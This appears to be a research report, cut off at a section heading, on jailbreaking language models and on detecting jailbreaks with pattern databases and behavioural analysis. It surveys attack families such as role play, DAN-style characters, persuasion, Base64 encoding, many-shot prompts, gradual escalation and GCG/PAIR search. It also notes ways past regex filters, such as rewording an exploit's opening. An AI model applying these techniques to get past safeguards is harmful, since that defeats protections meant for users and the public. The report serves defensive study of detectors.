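# Jailbreaking language models and the limits of pattern databases and behavioural analysis

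## What a jailbreak is and how a deployed model is guarded

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The word comes from smartphones, whose owners "jailbreak" them to remove the manufacturer's restrictions. A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. Developers train these models on enormous collections of text, much of it from the internet, and some of what they learn is dangerous, such as how to write malicious software. Companies that offer models to the public therefore train them to decline certain requests, and use other programs to inspect what users send and what the model writes back. Many of those programs depend on a record of known jailbreaks. Others look for signs of an attack in the model's behaviour, whatever the attack's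 wording.

### Safety training and refusals

According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), training usually starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict raw text. In supervised fine-tuning, it then learns from a much smaller set of ideal answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer adjusts the first model until its answers score well. Developers use the later stages to teach refusals. For example, Anthropic trains its model Claude to refuse requests about producing biological or chemical weapons, according to the company's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

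Safety training of this kind mainly changes which inputs bring out what the model learned earlier, and does not reliably remove that knowledge. The model learns the boundary between what it answers and what it refuses only approximately, from examples. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a briefing from a Washington think tank, points out that no model generalises perfectly from its examples. Some jailbreaks set the model's training to follow instructions against its training to be safe. Others put a request into a form that the safety training never covered but the model still understands.

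### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

NIST classes a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack, in which the system's own user types something intended to get around the restrictions on the model's output. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes prompt injection as an attack in which a third party slips malicious instructions into a user's conversation with the AI. For example, someone might hide text in a web page telling any AI assistant that opens it to forward the reader's emails. The user who asked for a summary of the page has done nothing wrong and is usually the one harmed.

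Both attacks exploit the fact that a language model receives instructions and data as a single run of text and has no dependable way of telling them apart. Because the attacks share this weakness and sometimes overlap (a planted text may itself contain a jailbreak), people use the terms inconsistently. NIST also uses "direct prompt injection" for users' attempts to override the application designer's instructions, and the programmer and blogger Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. The distinction matters for detection. A web page that an assistant has to summarise should contain no commands to the assistant, so any such command is suspicious. But a user's prompt normally consists of commands, so the defender has to find some other clue.

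### Exploit and payload, universal and narrow

Suppose a publisher of detective novels runs a chatbot that may discuss its books but must never reveal the murderer. A reader asks who killed the colonel, and the chatbot declines. The reader then asks again at the end of a long paragraph that casts the chatbot as a retired inspector dictating her memoirs, and this time it answers. The question is the payload, the request that the safeguards should have stopped. The paragraph about the inspector is the exploit, the part that defeats the safeguards. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), a study of how jailbreaks change over time, represents a malicious prompt as *e* ∥ *p*, an exploit *e* joined to a payload *p*.

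If the inspector paragraph also extracts the endings of the publisher's other novels, it is a universal jailbreak, meaning one exploit that works with many payloads. If it works only because it relies on a peculiarity of the colonel's story, it is narrow. "Universal" here refers to the range of requests. An exploit that also works on models other than the one it was found on is usually called "transferable".

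Universal exploits are easy to share because anyone can paste in a new payload without changing anything else. JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 to 2024, listed them with a placeholder for the payload, and Piet and colleagues recovered 76 distinct single-message exploits from its archived pages. Narrow jailbreaks are harder to separate into exploit and payload, because the request often runs through the whole text. They are also common in public collections. The same researchers reviewed 2,674 prompts in JailbreakHub, a collection drawn from Reddit, Discord and similar places, and could use only 866 universal exploits without a payload and 72 with one. They discarded more than a thousand prompts that were long role-play stories, each written for a single purpose. Detection rates from two collections of "jailbreaks" may therefore measure quite different things.

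The severity of a jailbreak depends partly on its breadth and partly on what it unlocks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes detectors that deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, to leave a safety margin around the behaviour the company most wants to stop. A minor jailbreak gets only into this margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks scores breadth, the capability an attacker gains, the effort needed to turn the technique into an attack, and how easy the technique is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's existing tools gets the lowest rating, however broad it is.

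People can disagree about whether an answer is tolerable or the result of a jailbreak, so any count of successful attacks depends on someone's decision about what the safeguards were supposed to stop. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Anthropic's model Fable 5 after Amazon researchers prompted it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the bypass minor and said that weaker models on general release could find the same vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that the company also rejected a separate claim by an AI hacker, saying it was not a real jailbreak.

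### Where a check can sit

A detector is any system, separate from the model's own refusals, that flags suspected jailbreaks. It can be a list of forbidden phrases, a small trained classifier or a second language model. Developers place detectors at several points along the path of a request.

A check on the prompt runs before the text reaches the model, so it can stop an attack without using computation to generate an answer. However, it can judge only the prompt's wording. A check on the output examines the answer as the model writes it and can stop the model partway. It may catch an attack whose disguised prompt passed the first check, provided the answer is in plain language. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak detectors, also lists checks that read the model's internal activity while it runs. OpenAI added detectors of this type with GPT-5.6.

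Checks on stored logs run too late to block the answers they examine, but they have time to run slow analyses and compare many conversations. NIST's list of possible responses includes banning a user and repairing the weakness that the attack exposed. The simplest response for a check that runs during the conversation is to replace the answer with a stock refusal. Fable 5 instead passed blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

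To succeed against a guarded model, a jailbreak has to get past both the model's training and the detector. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the detector allows the exchange and a judge would still classify the response as harmful. Multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if the failures are independent. In that case, if one attack in ten succeeds against the model and the detector misses one in ten, both fail once in a hundred. But NIST warns that detectors may fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor. A detector built from a similar language model, with similar training data, could well miss the same attacks.

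### Why the detector changes faster than the model

Retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, and a change meant to fix one refusal can alter answers on unrelated subjects. Piet and colleagues observe that the safety training in deployed models often lags the latest jailbreaks by months or more. They retrained their detector every week, using a fine-tuned model with three billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A defender can replace such a detector without changing the main model.

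In the Fable 5 dispute, export controls took effect on June 12, 2026. By June 30, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests than before. Updates can loosen safeguards too. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that diverted about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model.

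### Counting hits and misses

Four rates describe how well all this works. Take an invented trial in which a detector receives 200 jailbreaks and 10,000 harmless prompts.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Harmless prompts | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Suppose a detector flags 180 out of 200 jailbreaks and 50 out of 10,000 harmless prompts. Its true positive rate, the share of jailbreaks it flags, is 90%. Its false negative rate, the share of jailbreaks it misses, is 10%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless prompts it flags, is 0.5%. Most detectors produce a score, and the defender chooses the threshold above which to raise an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless prompts, so a true positive rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. Since harmless prompts far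 outnumber attacks in real traffic, the tolerable false positive rate is usually very small.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that end in a harmful result. Suppose the model refuses 14 of the 20 jailbreaks that the detector let through and answers the other 6. The attack success rate is then 6 out of 200, or 3%, although the detector missed 10%. This rate is per attempt, so an attacker with a hundred independent tries would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

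Published percentages need careful reading because they are shares of different things. Anthropic reported that its first generation of input and output classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, and described this as blocking 95% of attacks. The 95% is a share of the attacks that would otherwise have got past Claude's safety training, not of all the attacks tried. OpenAI says that its model Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages measure the models' own refusals, not a detector's true positive rate.

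### The comparison with antivirus software

Piet and colleagues compare jailbreak detectors with antivirus software, which has to stop known attacks and should ideally catch new ones too. Antivirus programs have long combined two methods. They search files for signatures, which are distinctive byte sequences from malicious programs that analysts have already examined. They also monitor running programs and step in if one starts, for example, encrypting every document on the disk. A pattern database, meaning a collection of known jailbreaks together with the rules, similarity search or classifier built from it, corresponds to the signatures. Behavioural analysis corresponds to the monitoring, and looks for attacks in what the model outputs, how it reacts or how a user acts over time.

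The comparison holds less well when the input is free text. A processor executes exact instructions, so even if malware authors disguise their code, often automatically, the working instructions have to appear in some form before they can run. A scanner can wait until then to check them. A jailbreak doesn't depend on any particular string of characters. Its author can reword it, translate it or turn it into a story, and the model may still respond to the meaning.

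A chatbot's behaviour is also harder to interpret than a conventional program's. An operating system can record a program encrypting a disk, but a chatbot's misbehaviour usually consists of text, which a person or another system has to judge. The same text can be proper in one setting and harmful in another. Anthropic notes that security testers break into computer systems as part of their daily work, and that they differ from criminals in who they are and what authority they have. A model may also, by chance, refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time, so a failed attack does not prove that the prompt was safe.

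### New variants and new families

A pattern database can still recognise an unrecorded jailbreak if it is close enough to a recorded one. A new variant is an altered form of a recorded kind of jailbreak. In the publisher's case, the reader might replace the retired inspector with a retired judge. A new family uses a method that is not on record. For example, the reader might drop the characters and piece the ending together from the answers to twenty innocent-looking questions.

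To test a detector on variants, researchers can split a collection of jailbreaks by date, train the detector on the older part and try it on the rest. Piet and colleagues did this with universal jailbreaks from 2023, nearly all written by people. A detector trained on the first month caught 95.8% over the whole period at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and weekly retraining raised the detection rate to 99.7%. To test a detector on new families, researchers have to withhold a whole method from training. Piet and colleagues also tried their retrained detector on AutoDAN and GCG, two techniques absent from the training data, in which a program searches for text that defeats the safeguards. It flagged 10% of the AutoDAN prompts that drew a harmful response and 14% of the GCG prompts that did.

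Both techniques were already public, so they were new only to the detector. Such tests substitute a known method for one that nobody has invented yet, and the result depends on how much the withheld method differs from everything in the training data.

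## The main kinds of jailbreak and what each leaves for a detector to see

A jailbreak can be a long story, a polite appeal or a line of apparent gibberish. How easily it can be detected depends largely on which weakness in the model it exploits. An attacker who argues with the model's rules has to mention them. One who hides the request leaves odd-looking text, and one who spreads it over a slow conversation may send no message that looks suspicious on its own.

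### Two weaknesses in safety training

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two explanations for the failures of safety training, and several later classifications build on them.

One is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and an attacker can set these goals against each other. For example, a user can dictate a form for the answer that leaves no room for a refusal. The model has learned to obey harmless-looking requests about form, and once an answer has started in a cooperative tone, a refusal would be an unlikely continuation. When Wei and colleagues changed only the instructions about form, so that they no longer prevented a refusal, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers, so the conflict itself mattered and not just the extra text.

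Jailbreaks can also exploit mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand harmful requests in forms it has never learned to refuse. The standard example is Base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Large models learn it from internet text, but their safety training is unlikely to include requests written in it. GPT-4 could read such requests and answered many that it would have refused in English.

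Attacks built on the two ideas drew on-topic answers to over 96% of the harmful requests that Wei and colleagues tried on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, including all 32 requests taken from the developers' safety tests. The researchers did not check whether the answers were accurate, and all three models are long out of date. The researchers' explanation has held up better than the percentages, but it is still a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the reasons for specific failures as still poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation by combining techniques that a model resists individually, on the theory that its safety training did not cover the combination.

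Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A detector that handles fewer languages or encodings than the model has the same kind of gap as the model's safety training, and an attacker can exploit it in the same way.

### Role play and claimed authority

A role-play jailbreak gives the model a character or a fictional setting in which the forbidden answer would come naturally. The publisher's retired inspector is a mild example, and a more common character is an AI with no rules. In a claimed-authority jailbreak, the user asserts that the rules do not apply, perhaps because the conversation is in a special mode for developers. Both methods create competing objectives, because staying in character or obeying the supposed administrator leads to an answer, while safety training leads to a refusal.

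People readily use role play to attack models. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2026) gave 48 participants in a master's course in Rome two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. They collected 1,364 conversations and labelled the techniques used in each. The attack succeeded in 185 of them. Impersonation or fiction appeared in 696 conversations, of which 105 (about 15%) succeeded. Claims of special privilege succeeded in 11 of 100 conversations, and requests made without any technique succeeded in 7 of 110. The nine tasks varied widely in difficulty, so small differences in success rate between techniques mean little.

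Role play also worked well against newer models. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent eight open-weight models 264 harmful requests, first plainly and then inside known jailbreaks. The jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. The most effective categories were role play and templates, and "wrappers and schemas", which place the request inside a structured format. These figures are rough because the automated judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses in a human-labelled sample and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones.

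Three of the five large models in that test gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreak prompts than to the plain requests. They may have refused just because they detected the form of the jailbreak. If so, using such a conspicuous exploit made the attack less likely to succeed. But the models may also have failed to interpret the altered prompts, or the judge may have failed to interpret their answers. Maple and colleagues could not determine which explanation was correct.

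These exploits are easy to reuse. The most famous, DAN ("Do Anything Now"), can be combined with almost any harmful request. In *Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) rated more than thirty attack methods by how many different prompts each produces for a single harmful goal. They put DAN in the lowest band, with fewer than ten prompts. They also observe that hand-designed prompts generally reuse fixed patterns, which makes them easier to detect.

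The evidence available to a detector is mostly in the prompt. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, extracted the most frequent keywords from jailbreak prompts and found "openai" 107 times, "character" 55 times, "ethics" 44 times and "guidelines" 32 times. The most common keyword, "chatgpt", was little help in identifying jailbreaks because harmless prompts contain it too. Jailbreak prompts tend to discuss the model's maker and its policies, which someone who wants a recipe or code has no reason to do.

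A keyword list could also flag harmless users, since many write about AI ethics and many more play games with invented characters. The list would go out of date too, because "dan" appears on it 62 times and attackers can rename the character. A model that answers in character usually still answers in plain language, so checking the output gives a second chance to detect the jailbreak.

### Persuasion and moral appeal

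In persuasion, the user gives the model the kinds of reasons to help that work on people, such as claims that an expert approves, that others have already done it, or that the purpose is good. The user doesn't need to invent a character or special mode. These appeals fit competing objectives, because developers train models to be helpful and agreeable as well as to refuse harmful requests.

In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested seven principles of influence from the psychologist Robert Cialdini. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash for help making six regulated substances. Each persuasive prompt had a control of similar length, tone and context but without the persuasion. The researchers ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, or 126,000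 in all. The models complied in 35.3% of conversations with control prompts and 51.3% of those with persuasive prompts.

Compliance rose for all seven principles on all three models, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. Commitment, in which the user first gets the model to grant a milder, related request, produced the largest increase, from 47% to 83%. Appeals to a shared identity raised compliance from 23% to 45%, but praise raised it only from 19% to 26%. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles by these results, because the exact wording made a large difference. Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, describes one experiment in which Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance rose from 6% to 66% when the prompt changed only the asker's supposed relationship to the model.

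An earlier study by the same group found a larger effect on GPT-4o mini, from 33.4% to 72.1%. The newer models reason before they answer, which may have helped them, but the earlier study also used an easier request, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. For the newer study, the researchers picked substances that the models neither always refused nor always helped with. The result clearly shows that persuasion affects borderline decisions, but it is much weaker evidence about requests that a model refuses every time.

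A jailbreak can appeal to a good purpose. In the Rome exercise, the technique participants most often used alone was presenting the request as research or as otherwise low-risk. It was also the only technique that succeeded at least once on each of the nine tasks. Hawkins and colleagues added a category for moral arguments that the model ought to break its guidelines, because the existing classification did not cover them.

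An attacker can reuse a persuasive tactic with different wording each time. There are thousands of ways to express praise or urgency, and most of them also appear in ordinary polite messages. Some control prompts differed from the persuasive versions by only a few words, so a detector might have little to work with. The payload is usually visible, however, and a detector that looks for dangerous subjects could catch these prompts without recognising the persuasion. It would have more trouble with subjects that have many legitimate uses, such as chemistry or software security. The models' reasoning sometimes provided further evidence, in the form of an explicit remark that the user was trying to flatter them.

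### Disguise by encoding, rare language or verse

An attacker can also disguise the request instead of arguing for it. This is a pure case of mismatched generalisation. Wei and colleagues list disguises at three levels: characters, as in simple ciphers; words, as in replacing a sensitive term with a synonym or splitting it up; and the whole prompt, as in translation.

Reusing a role-play paragraph repeats its text, but reusing a disguise such as an encoding may not. Piet and colleagues' notation, an exploit *e* joined to a payload *p*, suits a paragraph that an attacker copies from one prompt to the next. Xu and colleagues use a more general form, *T*(*p*), where *T* is some transformation of the harmful request. Putting a paragraph in front of the request is one such transformation. An encoding is another, but it changes every character of the payload, so two attacks that use the same method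 may have no phrase in common. A database that stores prompts as text would not match them, although a program that recognises and reverses the encoding would recover the request.

This method works only if the model can understand the disguise. In Rome, encoding and obfuscation succeeded in 13 of 139 conversations, the lowest rate of the seven families, perhaps because a small model cannot decode much. Rare languages have the same limitation. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) used a language model to translate 720 requests into such languages for a test of detectors, and 74 translations still failed the quality check after five attempts. More capable models can read more disguises, which gives attackers more to choose from unless safety training and detectors keep up.

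A request written as verse is disguised less, because every word remains legible. A detector that checks for strange characters would find none, but a poem has a different form from the plain questions that probably make up most safety examples.

Encodings and rare languages leave a visible trace in the prompt, because few customers of an English-language service write in cipher. The trace shows that the prompt is unusual but doesn't reveal the request, and some unusual prompts are innocent, because programmers handle encoded data every day and speakers of rare languages use chatbots too. The answer may be easier to read than the prompt, but an attacker can ask for an encoded answer too, and Wei and colleagues found that encoding both was far more effective than encoding either alone. Townsend's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (August 2026) reports on instructions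 that stay encrypted until they reach a protected computing environment, so a scan of the submitted text cannot read them.

### Long contexts filled with examples

If a prompt shows a language model several questions answered in a certain style, the model will tend to answer the next question in the same style. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then adds the real request. The model's tendency to continue the pattern competes with its safety training. Mismatched generalisation may also contribute if the safety training examples were mostly short.

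A related method is to bury the request in a lot of harmless material. Giarrusso and colleagues classify this as cognitive overload. They describe very long prompts that push a model towards the limit of how much text it can handle, where its behaviour becomes less predictable. Overload techniques of all kinds appeared in 289 of their conversations and succeeded in 38.

An attacker can reuse a block of examples with a new request at the end. The block is conspicuous because it is long and repetitive, and its invented exchanges often contain harmful material. Harmless filler is much less noticeable, since people routinely paste long documents into chatbots. Long prompts can also be a problem for small classifiers, some of which accept only a limited amount of text at once. If a classifier processes the prompt in pieces, many of them could be harmless, with the brief request in only one. The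 output doesn't show how long the prompt was, but it contains the harmful answer if the attack works.

### Gradual conversations and split requests

In a gradual attack, the user starts with an innocent request and moves towards the real one over several messages. Each answer becomes part of the context for the next question and makes a refusal less consistent with what came before. The commitment principle in the persuasion study is a two-step version of this attack. The Rome participants relied on gradual escalation alone in 36 conversations and succeeded in 12, which is a high rate for the exercise but comes from a small sample.

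In a split request, the attacker divides the payload into parts that look harmless separately. If one prompt contains all the parts and the model has to reassemble them, the finished answer contains the harmful material, and a check on the output can find it. If the attacker asks for the parts in separate messages and puts the answers together themselves, each answer may contain nothing objectionable.

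Gradual attacks rely mainly on competing objectives, one of which is the model's tendency to stay consistent. Split requests work because safety training and most detectors judge one exchange at a time. Attackers can reuse the plan for either kind of attack but not the exact text, because they adapt each message to the previous answer. Xu and colleagues accordingly put all the multi-message attacks they reviewed in their most varied band, with more than a hundred possible prompts for a single goal. The evidence is in the sequence of messages, so a defender who wants to use it has to keep and compare them, possibly across several accounts.

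### Text found by automated search

A program can search for jailbreaks by trying many versions of a prompt and keeping those that bring the model closer to answering. The search doesn't require a theory of why they work, so the results may exploit either of the two weaknesses or a quirk of one model.

Search methods differ greatly in the text they produce. GCG uses the model's internal calculations to change a prompt piece by piece, and usually ends with a string that no person would write. PAIR has a second language model revise the prompt after each failure. *JailMeter* (2026) describes prompts generated this way as varied and readable by humans. Xu and colleagues rate GCG as producing fewer than ten different prompts for one goal, and PAIR more than a hundred.

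Researchers disagree about how reusable these prompts are. Waibl and colleagues regard them as tied to the model that the search ran on, so they included only the prompts' typical patterns when they tested detectors. But participants in the Rome exercise tried strings from earlier research on a model that had not been used to find them, and 12 of 51 attempts succeeded, a higher rate than any of the seven families achieved overall. These strings were not typical search results, because the exercise allowed ones that earlier studies had found to work on several models. Maple and colleagues found that attacks optimised for one model do not always work on others. A prompt found using one model may therefore work on another, but an attacker has to test it to find out.

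A nonsense string is easy to notice because it is so improbable as language. A readable prompt shows only the tactic the search settled on, such as role play. The search may also be visible. PAIR needs a reply from the target model after every attempt, which would leave a run of similar, mostly unsuccessful prompts in the provider's logs. GCG requires full access to a model, so an attacker runs it on a private copy of an open model, and the provider of the eventual target sees only the finished prompt.

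### How the published taxonomies differ

No standard list of families exists. Researchers have published many, and they sort jailbreaks by different properties.

Giarrusso and colleagues sort jailbreaks into seven families by how they influence the model: impersonation, privilege escalation, persuasion, cognitive overload, obfuscation, goal conflict and data poisoning. They use "data poisoning" to mean corrupting the conversation, not the training data, and include both many-shot prompts and gradual escalation under it. Xu and colleagues also list seven types, but several describe how the attacker produces the prompt, for example with another language model or by mutating a template. Maple and colleagues use four families, eight categories and seventeen mechanisms, all for single messages. Waibl and colleagues list thirteen techniques in three categories. Neither of the last two schemes covers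 attacks that build gradually over a conversation.

Different schemes can therefore group the same attack with quite different ones. Waibl and colleagues class GCG-type strings as obfuscation, alongside ciphers. Xu and colleagues group these strings with other searches that use a model's internal signals, and put ciphers with attacks on specific flaws. For the Rome data, Giarrusso and colleagues counted ready-made strings separately from all seven families.

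*PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compares 44 earlier classifications and label schemes in the neighbouring field of prompt injection and finds similar disorder. Some sort attacks by the attacker's goal, some by the route into the system and some by the method of generation. The paper's own scheme sorts them only by how the attacker constructs the text. It has six classes, based on what the text manipulates: the instruction itself, its apparent source, its legibility, the reason to comply, the situation or the form of the response.

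Attacks that combine techniques are also hard to classify. Maple and colleagues assign every attack to its dominant mechanism, which keeps counts simple. Giarrusso and colleagues allow several labels per conversation, so their counts for seven families total 2,296 across 1,364 conversations. Damianakis and Psounis likewise found that injections usually combine several techniques. Labelling is hard even with a taxonomy. On successful attacks, GPT-5 recovered 22% of the human annotators' family labels without the taxonomy and 26% with it.

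These choices affect what counts as a new family. A role-play prompt written by another language model may count as new under a scheme that sorts jailbreaks by how they are made, but would count as a variant under one that sorts them by their effect on the target model. A detector's reported success against "unseen" families and any claim that a collection covers every family therefore depend on where the researchers drew the boundaries.

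Software that compares prompts by meaning tends to group them by subject, so it may rate two requests about poison as more similar than two uses of the same exploit. Damianakis and Psounis instructed such a program to represent how a prompt was constructed instead of what it asked for. Its groupings then matched their classes clearly better than without the instruction, scoring about halfway between chance and a perfect match.

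### What the collections contain

Collections of jailbreaks are heavily weighted towards the methods people enjoy sharing. Hawkins and colleagues extended an earlier classification and counted labelled examples of fifteen patterns.

| Pattern | Examples |
|---|---|
| Character role play | 112 |
| Claiming to be a superior model | 38 |
| Simulating a jailbroken model | 34 |
| Claiming administrator mode | 22 |
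| Asking for contrasting answers | 22 |
| Assumed responsibility | 12 |
| Ethical appeal | 10 |
| Game setting | 8 |
| Text continuation | 4 |
| Arbitrary complexity | 4 |
| Logical reasoning | 2 |
| Program execution | 2 |
| Contradiction | 2 |
| Research experiment | 0 |
| Translation | 0 |

Role play accounts for 112 of the 272 examples, or 41%, and the three patterns of claimed privilege account for another 94. Seven of the fifteen patterns have four examples or fewer. The researchers could test their detector on only five withheld patterns, because the others had too few examples. They had also excluded prompts in other languages and random-looking strings, so the zero for translation partly reflects their selection. The research framing that participants in Rome often used also has no examples.

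A designed collection can be just as uneven in the other direction. Waibl and colleagues built 6,406 test prompts by applying each technique to the same requests. Encodings took almost no effort to produce, whereas a language model had to write each psychological scenario. Five psychological techniques, including role play, were therefore given only as many prompts between them as a single easily produced technique, and together they make up about 11% of the collection. A detector that was good at catching role play and poor at catching ciphers could do well on the examples from Hawkins and colleagues and badly on these.

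Attackers don't have to follow either distribution. Damianakis and Psounis found that participants in a public prompt-injection contest, who could adapt to the defences, favoured methods that are relatively rare in the standard test collections.

### Families and traces

The table lists where each family of jailbreak is most likely to leave evidence. An attack that combines families may leave evidence in several of these places, or one method may hide the evidence left by another.

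| Family | Main weakness | What an attacker can reuse | Trace in the prompt | Trace in the output | Trace across turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role play and claimed authority | Competing objectives | The text, with a new payload | Strong: characters, special modes, talk of rules | Harmful answer, often in character | Little |
| Persuasion and moral appeal | Competing objectives | The principle, in new words | Weak for the exploit; the payload is usually plain | Harmful answer in plain language | Some, if a milder request comes first |
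| Encoding and rare language | Mismatched generalisation | The transformation | Unusual text, but hidden meaning | Readable unless the answer is also in code | Little |
| Verse | Mismatched generalisation | The form | Unusual form, ordinary words | Harmful answer, possibly also in verse | Little |
| Contexts filled with examples | Competing objectives, perhaps both | The block of examples | Strong: length, repetition, harmful examples | Harmful answer | Little |
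| Gradual conversation | Competing objectives | The plan | Weak in any one message | Often only in the last answers | Strong: steady escalation |
| Request split across messages | Judgement of one exchange at a time | The plan | Weak in any one message | Possibly none in any one answer | The main evidence |
| Search that produces nonsense strings | Either, or a quirk of the model | Sometimes the string | Strong: improbable text | Harmful answer | None if the search ran on a private copy |
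| Search that produces readable text | Either, or a quirk of the model | Sometimes the prompt | Depends on the method found | Harmful answer | Repeated similar attempts |

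## How a database of known jailbreaks works and why it falls behind

A pattern database detects jailbreaks by the traces they leave in the prompt. To build one, defenders collect prompts that people have already used as jailbreaks, separate them from other prompts, and choose a way to compare new prompts with the collection. The database falls behind because defenders can add a new jailbreak only after someone has found it.

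### Building the record

Piet and colleagues built a dataset of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023. They would have preferred real traffic from a model provider, but privacy restrictions ruled that out, so they combined three public sources.

Most of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, where visitors voted for the exploits that worked. The researchers used the votes in 188 archived copies of the site to simulate which exploits people would have used each day. They assumed that a novice picks an exploit with a probability proportional to its net votes, while an experienced user picks in proportion to how fast the votes are rising. Suppose one exploit has 90 net votes and gains 1 a day, while another has 10 and gains 9 a day. The novice picks the first exploit 90% of the time, and the experienced user picks the second 90% of the time.

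Ten draws a day, split about evenly between novices and experienced users, produced 3,000 jailbreaks, but they all came from the site's 76 exploits. Two of these were never popular enough to be drawn, and the other 74 appeared about 40 times each on average.

The other 900 jailbreaks came from JailbreakHub, whose existing labels were too inaccurate to train a detector. Only 866 of its 2,674 distinct prompts were universal exploits without a payload, and another 72 were universal exploits with one. The researchers found them by running keyword searches and then labelling the remaining 1,320 prompts by hand.

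Most of the exploits had a gap for a harmful request. The researchers filled each gap with a different request from a pool of more than 3,900. If they had reused a few requests, a detector could have scored well by memorising those requests instead of recognising the exploits.

A database of jailbreaks also needs harmless prompts, so that a classifier can learn the difference and a defender can measure false alarms. The researchers took these from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. Some WildChat users had tried jailbreaks, so the researchers ran the prompts through Mistral-7B, a small open model, examined the 1,200 that drew a toxic answer, and found 54 jailbreaks. Any jailbreak that failed against Mistral could still be among the prompts labelled harmless.

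Collections of jailbreaks can be much less varied than their size suggests. In *ShieldLearner*, Ni, Wang and Wang (2025) started with 6,405 jailbreaks from two public collections and had 858 left after removing duplicates and close copies. Each entry in their system's "Pattern Atlas" contains a type of attack, an explanation of the feature that identifies it, and an example.

### Exact text and text rules

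The simplest way to use a record is to check whether a new prompt contains the same text as an old one. While cleaning their data, Piet and colleagues compared the first 150 characters of prompts to find out whether a JailbreakHub prompt was a copy of a JailbreakChat exploit. This works for copied exploits because the payload can change while the opening stays the same. It also causes few false alarms, since someone with an innocent question is unlikely to type the same 150 characters. But an attacker can defeat the check by rewriting the first sentence. If the publisher's database contains the retired inspector's opening words, a reader who introduces a retired judge in different words will get past the check.

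A text rule covers a range of wordings. Programmers usually write these rules as regular expressions, patterns that can allow for alternative words and gaps. For example, a rule might match any verb meaning "disregard" if the word "instructions" follows within five words. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes a library of such rules. When a rule matches, the system can let the prompt through with a warning attached, replace the matching words, or block the prompt.

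Simple disguises would defeat these rules, so a filter usually tries to undo any disguise first. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines a filter with 93 regular expressions, 16 of them for jailbreaks. The filter replaces lookalike letters from other alphabets, decodes Base64 and several other encodings, and checks every rule against four versions of the text. It can undo only the disguises its programmers anticipated. To reduce false alarms, it also ignores weak signs of an attack if the prompt contains ordinary work words such as "debug" or "explain", which an attacker could presumably add.

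Defenders can also combine rules with other methods. The open-source tool NOVA does this with a rule format inspired by YARA, which malware analysts use to write signatures. A single NOVA rule can contain exact words, regular expressions, a test of similarity in meaning, and a question about the prompt for a language model to answer.

Text rules may do well on the examples their author had in mind and badly on others. In HackerNoon's *Separating Detection Authority From Enforcement Authority in LLM Security*, a developer reports testing 174 patterns he had written. They caught 96.9% of 65 attacks he had selected, but only 8.7% of 1,000 jailbreaks collected from the internet. This is one person's test of his own software. The 1,000 prompts also came from the collection that Piet and colleagues found badly labelled, so some may not have been jailbreaks in the strict sense.

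The cleaning of JailbreakHub gives another rough estimate. Piet and colleagues noticed that universal jailbreaks often reused a few stock phrases, such as a request to confirm that the model had understood. They searched for these phrases after removing the role-play stories and got 318 matches, of which 223 were universal jailbreaks. They found another 643 by hand. The search therefore found about 26% of the 866 exploits, and 30% of its matches were wrong. The researchers were searching to save labelling time, and someone designing a detector would have written more rules, but most of these exploits still did not contain the obvious phrases.

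### Similarity of embeddings

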